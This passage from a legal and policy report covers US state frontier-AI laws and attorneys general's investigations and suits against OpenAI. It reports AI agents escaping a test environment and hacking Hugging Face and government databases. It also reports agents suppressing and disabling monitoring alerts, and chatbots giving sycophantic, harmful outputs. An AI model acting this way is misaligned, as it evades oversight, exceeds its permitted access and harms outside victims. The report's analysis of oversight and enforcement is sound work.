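3. a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions might not cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in, so officials may not be told of every serious loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about both points because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability at the time.

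Under SB 53, developers may not stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

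The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people to whom an employee may report also omits outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss Balesni and Korbak over how they communicated with evaluators, as they believe, this part of SB 53 may not help them.

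A large developer that violates its own framework, fails to report an incident, withholds a required document or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### Where sincerity has legal weight

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not mention consumers or advertising, so it should cover what an executive tells an attorney general in a private meeting. General deception law may not cover such a statement.

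The California Legislature made one exception to the ban, for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the situation. An executive's sincerity can help the company here, but only if the executive also had good grounds for the statement.

Suppose an executive announces that the company's AI agents cannot get out of their testing environment, and a week later some of them do. If he relied on a competent, recent test, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect the company. If he believed the claim only because nobody had told him otherwise, he spoke in good faith but perhaps not reasonably, and the company could be liable. If an engineer had shown him a way out on the morning of the announcement, he could hardly claim good faith.

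The case is harder if the engineer knew about the hole and the executive did not. The California Legislature did not specify whose good faith matters in a company of several thousand people, or which side has to prove it. A company should not be able to protect itself by keeping its chief executive ignorant, and a court could use the reasonableness requirement to prevent that. The executive would have to explain why he made a confident claim about the fence without asking the people who built it.

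The exception covers only statements. A company that fails to follow its framework or to report an incident cannot use it, even if everyone meant well. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place. Bonta might lose a case under the act because an executive had spoken reasonably and in good faith, but still win under general deception law, where an honest belief is not usually a defence.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. A start-up that had spent heavily on training a model and earned almost nothing from it could break the ban without risking a fine under that law.

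### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced much of the bill with text from California's law.

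The amendment removed the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases. That prohibition would have let New York's attorney general argue that a model was too dangerous to release even if the company's framework allowed it. She now has to rely mainly on the company's own rules, as Bonta does.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. SB 53 gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident, so a company that investigates slowly may be able to delay the deadline.

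New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers must fund it. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, which could matter a great deal if it hires people who understand the technology. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. The act gives the office no power to refuse a company because its models are unsafe, so the filing system is a register rather than a licence. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a very small sum for a business with revenue above $500 million.

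The penalty for a more serious violation is $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. The act has the same good-faith exception as California's, but no whistleblower protections of its own.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on what developers write about themselves.

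The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits to begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

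The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The ban on false statements is in the same part of the act as the framework, so the auditor should also consider whether the company has told the truth about its safety practices. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

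Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares would plainly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit it. The Illinois attorney general may have to take a position on such arrangements before the first audits.

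The company still chooses and pays the auditor. It can redact trade secrets and security details from the report sent to the attorney general, who may have to use other powers to see them. The audit also measures compliance with the framework more than the framework's quality. A company could get a clean report for faithfully applying thresholds that were much too lenient.

Even so, audits should make promises more credible. In the earlier example, keeping a promise costs $50 million and the expected fine for breaking it is $200,000. Suppose an annual audit raised the chance of detection to 80%, and the company had already broken the law once, so it faced a fine of up to $3 million. The expected fine would then be up to $2.4 million, still too small to deter the company from breaking its promise. The published report would matter more, because customers, investors and 49 other attorneys general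 could read it.

A company with something to hide might skip the audit and risk a $1 million penalty. But everyone would see that no report had appeared, and officials could infer why.

### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills to regulate AI auditors, but California does not require developers to undergo an audit.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the state does not endorse any AI system. If somebody sues over harm from a system, the fact that it underwent an audit meeting the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

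An early draft would have helped the companies much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a digest of a version under which private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, had an "advanced" set of standards for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, but this provision and the earlier one were both dropped.

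AB 1405 aims to keep auditors honest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

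The five laws compare as follows:

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents in 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents in 72 hours; register | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | 1 January 2027 |
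| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents in 72 hours; register; protect whistleblowers; hire an auditor every year | An independent auditor; the state emergency agency; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state sets criteria for expert assessors | Government Operations Agency | An assessor can lose its designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
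| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |

None of the five laws gives a company credit for its reputation or for years of good conduct. Anthropic and xAI have the same deadlines and face the same maximum fines if they meet the same thresholds of size and computing power. A bad record does matter in New York and Illinois, where a second violation can cost three times as much as the first. An attorney general may still consider a company's good conduct when deciding whom to investigate.

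### The company writes the standard

A weakness of all three frontier laws is that they specify which subjects a company's framework must cover but mostly let the company decide what to promise. One company might treat a model as dangerous when it gives a biology student any useful help with a weapon, and another only when it can guide the student through the whole process. Both could comply with the law, though the second would allow much more risk.

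The penalties may even encourage companies to promise fewer safeguards. Lawyers will notice that a company that promises ten safeguards and delivers nine has broken its framework, even though it does more than a company that promises five and delivers them all. Researchers can counter this incentive to some extent by publicly comparing frameworks and asking why one is so much thinner than another, and New York's demand for detail should help.

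A company can also change its own safety rules without anyone's permission. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but nobody has to accept that justification. The act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. It could require Anthropic to explain the change, but not to keep the pledge.

The 30-day period creates another difficulty. Suppose a company loosens a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that the old threshold would have blocked, and publishes the new version on 30 March. It could argue that it had followed the framework in force at the time. The attorney general could reply that the public was entitled to rely on the published version until the company replaced it. The wording does not clearly settle the dispute, and she would need internal records to find out whether the company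 changed the threshold before or after the release.

This is still an improvement on a voluntary framework, because the company has to say what it changed and why. If it gives a false reason, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute over what OpenAI's safety framework required arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that the framework required safeguards to keep a model at that level from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken the law by failing to comply with its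 own framework.

OpenAI denied it. The company acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones, which gave its critics a second reason to object.

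Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven.

OpenAI may have been entirely sincere about what it intended, but SB 53's good-faith exception would not settle whether it had complied with its safety framework. The exception could protect the company's statement that it had complied, but a court would have to decide what the framework required before ruling on a charge that it had not. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous sentence against the party that wrote it. They might not apply that rule to a safety framework, and a company facing a penalty can argue that it should not have to pay for breaking a rule nobody could clearly understand. But if judges never applied it, companies would have good reason to write ambiguously.

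An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could have helped by reading the framework before the argument started, comparing it with what OpenAI did and reporting any material difference. But the auditor could not have stopped OpenAI from rewriting the sentence for its next model.

### The case against binding rules

Businesses object to these laws on several grounds, most immediately cost. Each state has its own forms, deadlines and officials, and Levi and colleagues call the result an "emerging patchwork". Safety staff who have to fill in several versions of the same report have less time to test models.

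Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and as amounting in practice to a national standard. A developer can usually write one framework that satisfies all three and use a single 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Most of the cost falls on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the main ones had already written frameworks. The audit will be a new expense, and its size is not yet known.

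A more serious objection is that the science is too young. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" in testimony summarised by Citizen Portal. She argued that AI auditors have no objective standards, and that a register without standards would spread questionable audits and create distrust. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that some industry groups also dispute Illinois's audit requirement.

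Bennett had a point. An accountant can compare a company's books with rules the profession has refined over generations, but experts disagree about how to test whether a model is deceiving its developers. A bad audit could do harm by persuading an official to stop asking questions, much as Boeing's good reputation did.

Lawmakers responded partly by allowing time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that Illinois gave safety experts about a year and a half to build the auditing capacity the law will need. California allowed more than two years for its register. Under SB 813, it will also convene engineers from competing companies, along with safety experts, to help identify standards. Auditors can start with questions that need no new science, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework and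 whether anyone overruled the results.

Another problem is rigidity. Legislators chose 10²⁶ operations as a rough sign of a powerful model, but a developer may find ways to build an equally dangerous one with less computing power. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The states avoided rigidity in the safety measures by letting companies write and revise their own frameworks. Critics who call the laws too rigid and critics who call them too weak are often objecting to that choice for opposite reasons. A legislature that wanted firmer rules would have to decide which tests are good enough to require, and it would probably get some of them wrong.

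The best argument for legislating before the science is settled is that a state that waited might have no incident reports or audits to learn from when it needed them. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, said the bill was about putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

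### Federal attempts to block state laws

Some opponents of state AI laws want the federal government to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order on 11 December, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

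Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case, because frontier models cross state borders and a legislature in Albany or Springfield can affect how a company in San Francisco serves customers in Texas. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute; only Congress or a court can displace one. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Newsom was more conciliatory, calling for "sustained action from every level of government" (MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

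The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York may let a developer report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard, and Illinois extends this option to its whole act if the federal standard includes comparable audits. If Congress replaced the state acts with a weaker law, state attorneys general would have to rely on general consumer protection law, provided that Congress had not displaced that too.

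### Companies that ask for rules

AI companies have asked for binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI urged California in August 2025 not to duplicate rules made elsewhere, then called for binding obligations in a 2026 letter to Newsom. Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models in his essay of 30 November 2026. That would go further than any of the state laws, which require developers to describe and follow their own testing methods but do not prescribe a test.

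A sincere company has good reason to want such a law. If it delays a model to improve safety, it loses customers to rivals that do not, and a rule that binds everyone removes much of that disadvantage. A cynical company may want the same law because it can afford to comply and a smaller competitor cannot, or because a mild federal statute would replace stricter state ones. A general request for regulation takes little effort to make, so an official cannot easily use it to tell the two apart.

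A state official learns more when a company supports a particular bill, including its penalties, while legislators can still change it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was modest evidence of this kind, because the bill mostly required what Anthropic already did. The official should also look at political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. Brockman gives in a personal capacity, so his donations do not prove that OpenAI's request is insincere. But an official who receives such a request could reasonably ask the company which bill it supports, whether it would accept independent audits and larger fines, and whether it wants the new law to replace the ones she can already enforce.

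## What state officials did when assurances were followed by incidents

In December 2025, eleven weeks after Bonta called Altman "authentically committed", 42 of his fellow attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and its competitors asking for something more definite. By the end of November 2026, at least four states had served subpoenas on OpenAI and at least ten had sued it. These actions are a better guide to how much officials rely on assurances than their statements about an executive's sincerity.

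### The letter of December 2025

The coalition of Attorneys General (2025) sent its letter of 9 December to 13 chatbot makers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The letter had 42 signatories, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Bonta did not sign. The coalition objected to "sycophantic" outputs, in which a chatbot flatters or agrees with people to win their approval, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead. It linked such outputs to several deaths, to poisonings and to hospital admissions for psychosis.

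The attorneys general partly blamed a common training method, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so the model may learn to agree with someone who is wrong or in danger. In their letter, the attorneys general supported this explanation by citing OpenAI's candid account of its own difficulties with sycophancy, published seven months earlier in May 2025. They also used the account as evidence that developers knew of the danger.

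The letter set out 16 safeguards, which fall into seven groups:

| Subject | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | Write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs and train the people who rate answers; test models before release; write policies against manipulative design |
| Release and recall | Commit publicly to releasing safety test results before a launch; recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous outputs |
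| Responsibility | Keep revenue out of decisions about model safety; name the executives responsible and judge their performance partly on safety; protect staff who raise concerns |
| Outside scrutiny | Accept independent audits and child safety assessments that regulators can see; let outsiders test models before release and publish without the company's approval |
| Public records | Log incidents and response times; report data sources and the areas where a model may be biased or sycophantic |
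| Users | Keep a warning permanently on screen; tell people who have been exposed to harmful outputs |
| Children and emergencies | Block outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents; suit conversations to the user's age; publish a protocol for alerting parents, doctors or the police |

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to confirm that they would do all this. In a sense this was a request for another assurance, and the letter did not require any company to give one. But the attorneys general had written the terms themselves, and most were specific. Anyone can see whether a chatbot displays a warning or a company has published an incident log.

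The demand that outside evaluators be free to publish without editorial control came nine months before Amodei promised to allow it, and in November 2026 OpenAI was still negotiating narrower terms. The demand to keep revenue out of safety decisions resembles a condition that Bonta and Jennings had obtained from OpenAI that October, though they had needed a pending restructuring to get it.

The signatories included the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Delaware, Florida, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia. Within a year, each of those seven offices had subpoenaed or sued OpenAI.

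### Florida's suit and New York's subpoena

Florida acted first, in April 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University the year before. Lyn reports that the suspect allegedly used the chatbot as a confidant and received advice from it on what to do.

The civil suit followed on 1 June. PPC Land describes a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten counts. Florida asked for penalties, damages, the surrender of profits by OpenAI, and an injunction, a court order that would make the company change its conduct. An injunction matters more than a fine if the state is concerned about future models. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings". Altman's feelings about safety would not rebut that allegation,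 which the state can try to prove by establishing who warned the company, when, and what it did next.

On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a coalition of 42 states. This coalition is the same size as the earlier one but may not have the same members. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that the subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep-learning models and internal policies. According to Lyn, it also covered sycophancy, the main subject of the December letter.

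The request about engagement and retention shows how an official can investigate motive without asking anyone to describe it. If OpenAI's managers rewarded teams for keeping teenagers in conversation longer, the targets and bonuses should be on paper. Any decision to give up some engagement to make the product safer should also be documented, and in that case the subpoena would help the company.

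OpenAI answered with another assurance. "We are committed to learning, improving, and getting this right," it said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. It also pointed to its parental controls.

A subpoena shows only that the attorney general wants to see the documents for herself. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, and many investigations end without a charge.

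### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The states first responded collectively on 3 August, in the letter that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sent with 14 colleagues. In the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, she complained that the company had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been vague about it in public. The coalition demanded a halt to the tests and asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing.

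These two requests protected evidence that did not depend on what OpenAI chose to say. They may have been more useful than the demand to stop testing, because the coalition had no power to halt a test by letter. A company that destroys records after officials have told it to keep them risks serious trouble in any later lawsuit, and an employee who knows that 15 attorneys general are watching may find it easier to speak.

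The demand for a halt had a drawback, which the coalition partly recognised by making the halt temporary. Developers test a model's hacking ability to find out how dangerous it is, so a developer that stopped testing but kept training would know less about what it was building. But OpenAI had to prove that it could control the tests before it resumed them, and Altman's statements about his intentions could not have proved that.

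Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had signed the August letter, and by 24 August he had also subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta took a little longer, announcing a formal investigation in early September and serving a subpoena at the end of the month. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The California Attorney General's Office said it was asking OpenAI "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks, so the inquiry had already grown beyond the Hugging Face hack. It also invited anyone with information to come forward. In September Bonta had also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys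 general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, citing incidents at several leading developers.

OpenAI's reply to the subpoena was more concrete than its reply in June. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told CBS News that the company had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, continued a wider review of its models' behaviour, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The review had found more incidents. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

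### Eight suits and a federal inquiry

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the states' shared allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

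The suits are mainly about the chatbot, but Iowa and Nebraska also cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas asked its court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI had adequate safeguards. The August letter had requested something similar, but a judge can order it. Other remedies vary by state and include civil penalties, orders against misleading safety claims and, in some cases, the deletion of personal data that OpenAI allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

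Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, objected to the whole system of trusting companies. He said AI developers "are asked to police themselves" and that OpenAI had done it very poorly (McLaughlin, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026). He also thought it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 AI bills and most had not received even a committee vote (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026).

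Bird quoted Altman, who had recently told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird replied that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Most people accept a similar trade-off with cars, and an official can learn more from Altman's remark than from "safety is our top priority", because he admits that safety competes with other aims. Executives who noticed Bird's reply may conclude that the vaguer statement is safer to make.

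OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield told McLaughlin that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. OpenAI conceded that no system is perfect and promised to keep working with experts. Its protections include parental controls, reminders to take a break and default safeguards for users under 18. A court may give OpenAI some credit for these features, but the states argue in part that the company's marketing went further than the features justified.

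Politics may explain some of this activity. Six of the eight offices were on the ballot three weeks after the suits, and few voters object to protecting children from a technology company. But Bonta sued 13 days after the election, too late to gain votes from it that year. Republican and Democratic attorneys general also reached similar conclusions about OpenAI, on an issue where President Trump had tried to restrain the states.

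On the same day as the eight suits, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. A person familiar with the inquiry said the agency planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI answered that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would engage constructively.

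The FTC asked for both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what each company told customers with what was happening inside the company. Anthropic received a demand as long as OpenAI's, despite its better reputation for safety. The results may help state officials, although federal investigations can take years and the FTC does not have to share everything it finds.

Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) notes that it came a year after the same department had cleared the company's restructuring. Jennings had obtained safety conditions and a right to advance notice of major changes. She chose to compel answers even though she was better placed than almost any other official to get them by asking.

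### California's suit and OpenAI's defence

Bonta's position had changed a good deal by the time he sued on 16 November. He had said in 2025 that the concessions he secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*). Thirteen months later he blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

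The two statements do not strictly contradict each other or Bonta's impression of Altman, since a sincere executive can run a careless company. But if Bonta's allegations are true, his favourable impression in 2025 did not help him foresee what happened in 2026, and his written conditions did not prevent it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its tests. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. On the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could answer that the public gains a lot from knowing what such models can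 do. The state will presumably reply that it objects only to testing without proper containment.

In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure has caused confusion because Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, which sounds like 80 attacks. Some of the episodes may have harmed nobody outside the company. If the allegations are right, others were clearly serious, such as those in which agents broke into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information or gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

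The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state alleges that the company "thwarted" its investigation and answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company said it had briefed the office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

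Both accounts could be accurate. In a briefing, the company decides what to present, so an official can sit through many briefings and still not get the logs and messages she asked for. But Bonta sued only about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and companies often take months to produce documents in a large investigation. OpenAI also had legitimate reasons to redact some documents, such as protecting the victims' security. A judge who sees the correspondence will be able to tell whether OpenAI was slow or obstructive.

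OpenAI's other defence is that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as Pusateri put it. That is a fair point about the industry, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. The company can also point out that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press. It called the attack a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reports, and promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly.

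Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could have two benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement could prevent the second benefit, because the public would then see little of the evidence.

By early December 2026 no court had ruled on any of the allegations against OpenAI in these state suits.

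### Where good conduct counts

OpenAI's statements of commitment did not stop any of these officials from investigating it. Its conduct can still affect what happens next, because laws and enforcement policies reward certain kinds of behaviour. Attorneys general rarely set out in writing how much a company can gain by cooperating with them, but lawmakers and other agencies have written down some of the factors that count:

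| Written rule | What counts in a company's favour | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's AI law of 2025, which bans a few intentional misuses of AI | Finding a violation through its own testing, or correcting it within 60 days of the attorney general's notice | No liability, or no suit |
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies | Cooperation, good faith and a clean record | A smaller penalty |
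| California's Unfair Competition Law | A violation that was brief, minor or not wilful, and any other relevant circumstance | A smaller penalty |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2001 statement on cooperation | Policing itself, reporting promptly, repairing the damage and helping investigators | Lighter charges, or none |

Only the first row comes from a law about AI, and it would probably not cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which nobody at OpenAI intended. The department that enforces New York's cybersecurity rule will also house the state's new AI office, which could adopt a similar list for its own decisions. However, only the attorney general can sue over violations of the RAISE Act.

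These rules address sincerity under the terms "good faith" and "wilfulness". It affects how harshly the state responds once someone has established a violation, so an executive's sincerity is not a reason to forgo an investigation.

The total penalty in California could depend heavily on how the judge counts violations, because the state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both the Foundation and the company, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted each of California's 39 million residents as the victim of a misleading statement, the maximum would be nearly $100 billion for each defendant. The judge has wide discretion between these extremes, guided partly by the defendant's conduct. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading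 marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

Prompt self-reporting is harder to judge. OpenAI deserves little credit for reporting the Hugging Face attack, since the victim already knew about it. It deserves more credit for the incidents it found in its own review and then disclosed, because outsiders might never have connected some of them to the company.

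Officials face a dilemma over whether to use a company's own disclosures against it. Bonta's complaint relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. According to the Associated Press, it also cites the company's October report that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If every disclosure is used in a lawsuit, companies will want to look less closely and write less down. But if disclosure gave companies immunity, they could run reckless tests and report them afterwards.

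The usual compromise is to use the disclosure as evidence but reduce the penalty because of it. This works only if companies know about the reduction in advance, and most state offices have not published one. An attorney general could, with little effort, publish a short statement of what an AI developer can expect if it reports an incident within days, hands over its logs and warns the victims. Laws that require incident reports also help, since a company that must disclose anyway has less to lose by doing it early.

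A company's repairs can also affect whether a court grants an injunction. California courts may refuse one if there is no reasonable probability that the conduct will happen again. OpenAI could argue that its new controls make another incident like the Hugging Face one unlikely. Its commitment to safety would be directly relevant here, because the judge would be predicting its behaviour. The judge would still want evidence that the controls work, and could doubt changes that a defendant made under threat of a lawsuit.

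Most cases end in a settlement, which is probably where cooperation helps a company most. New York's attorney general can close a case by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the conduct in question. If the company breaks the promise, proof of the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the underlying law, which the company must then rebut. An official negotiating such a promise with an AI developer could ask the company to name its controls, let outsiders check them and publish an account of what went wrong, which would provide some of the openness of a trial.

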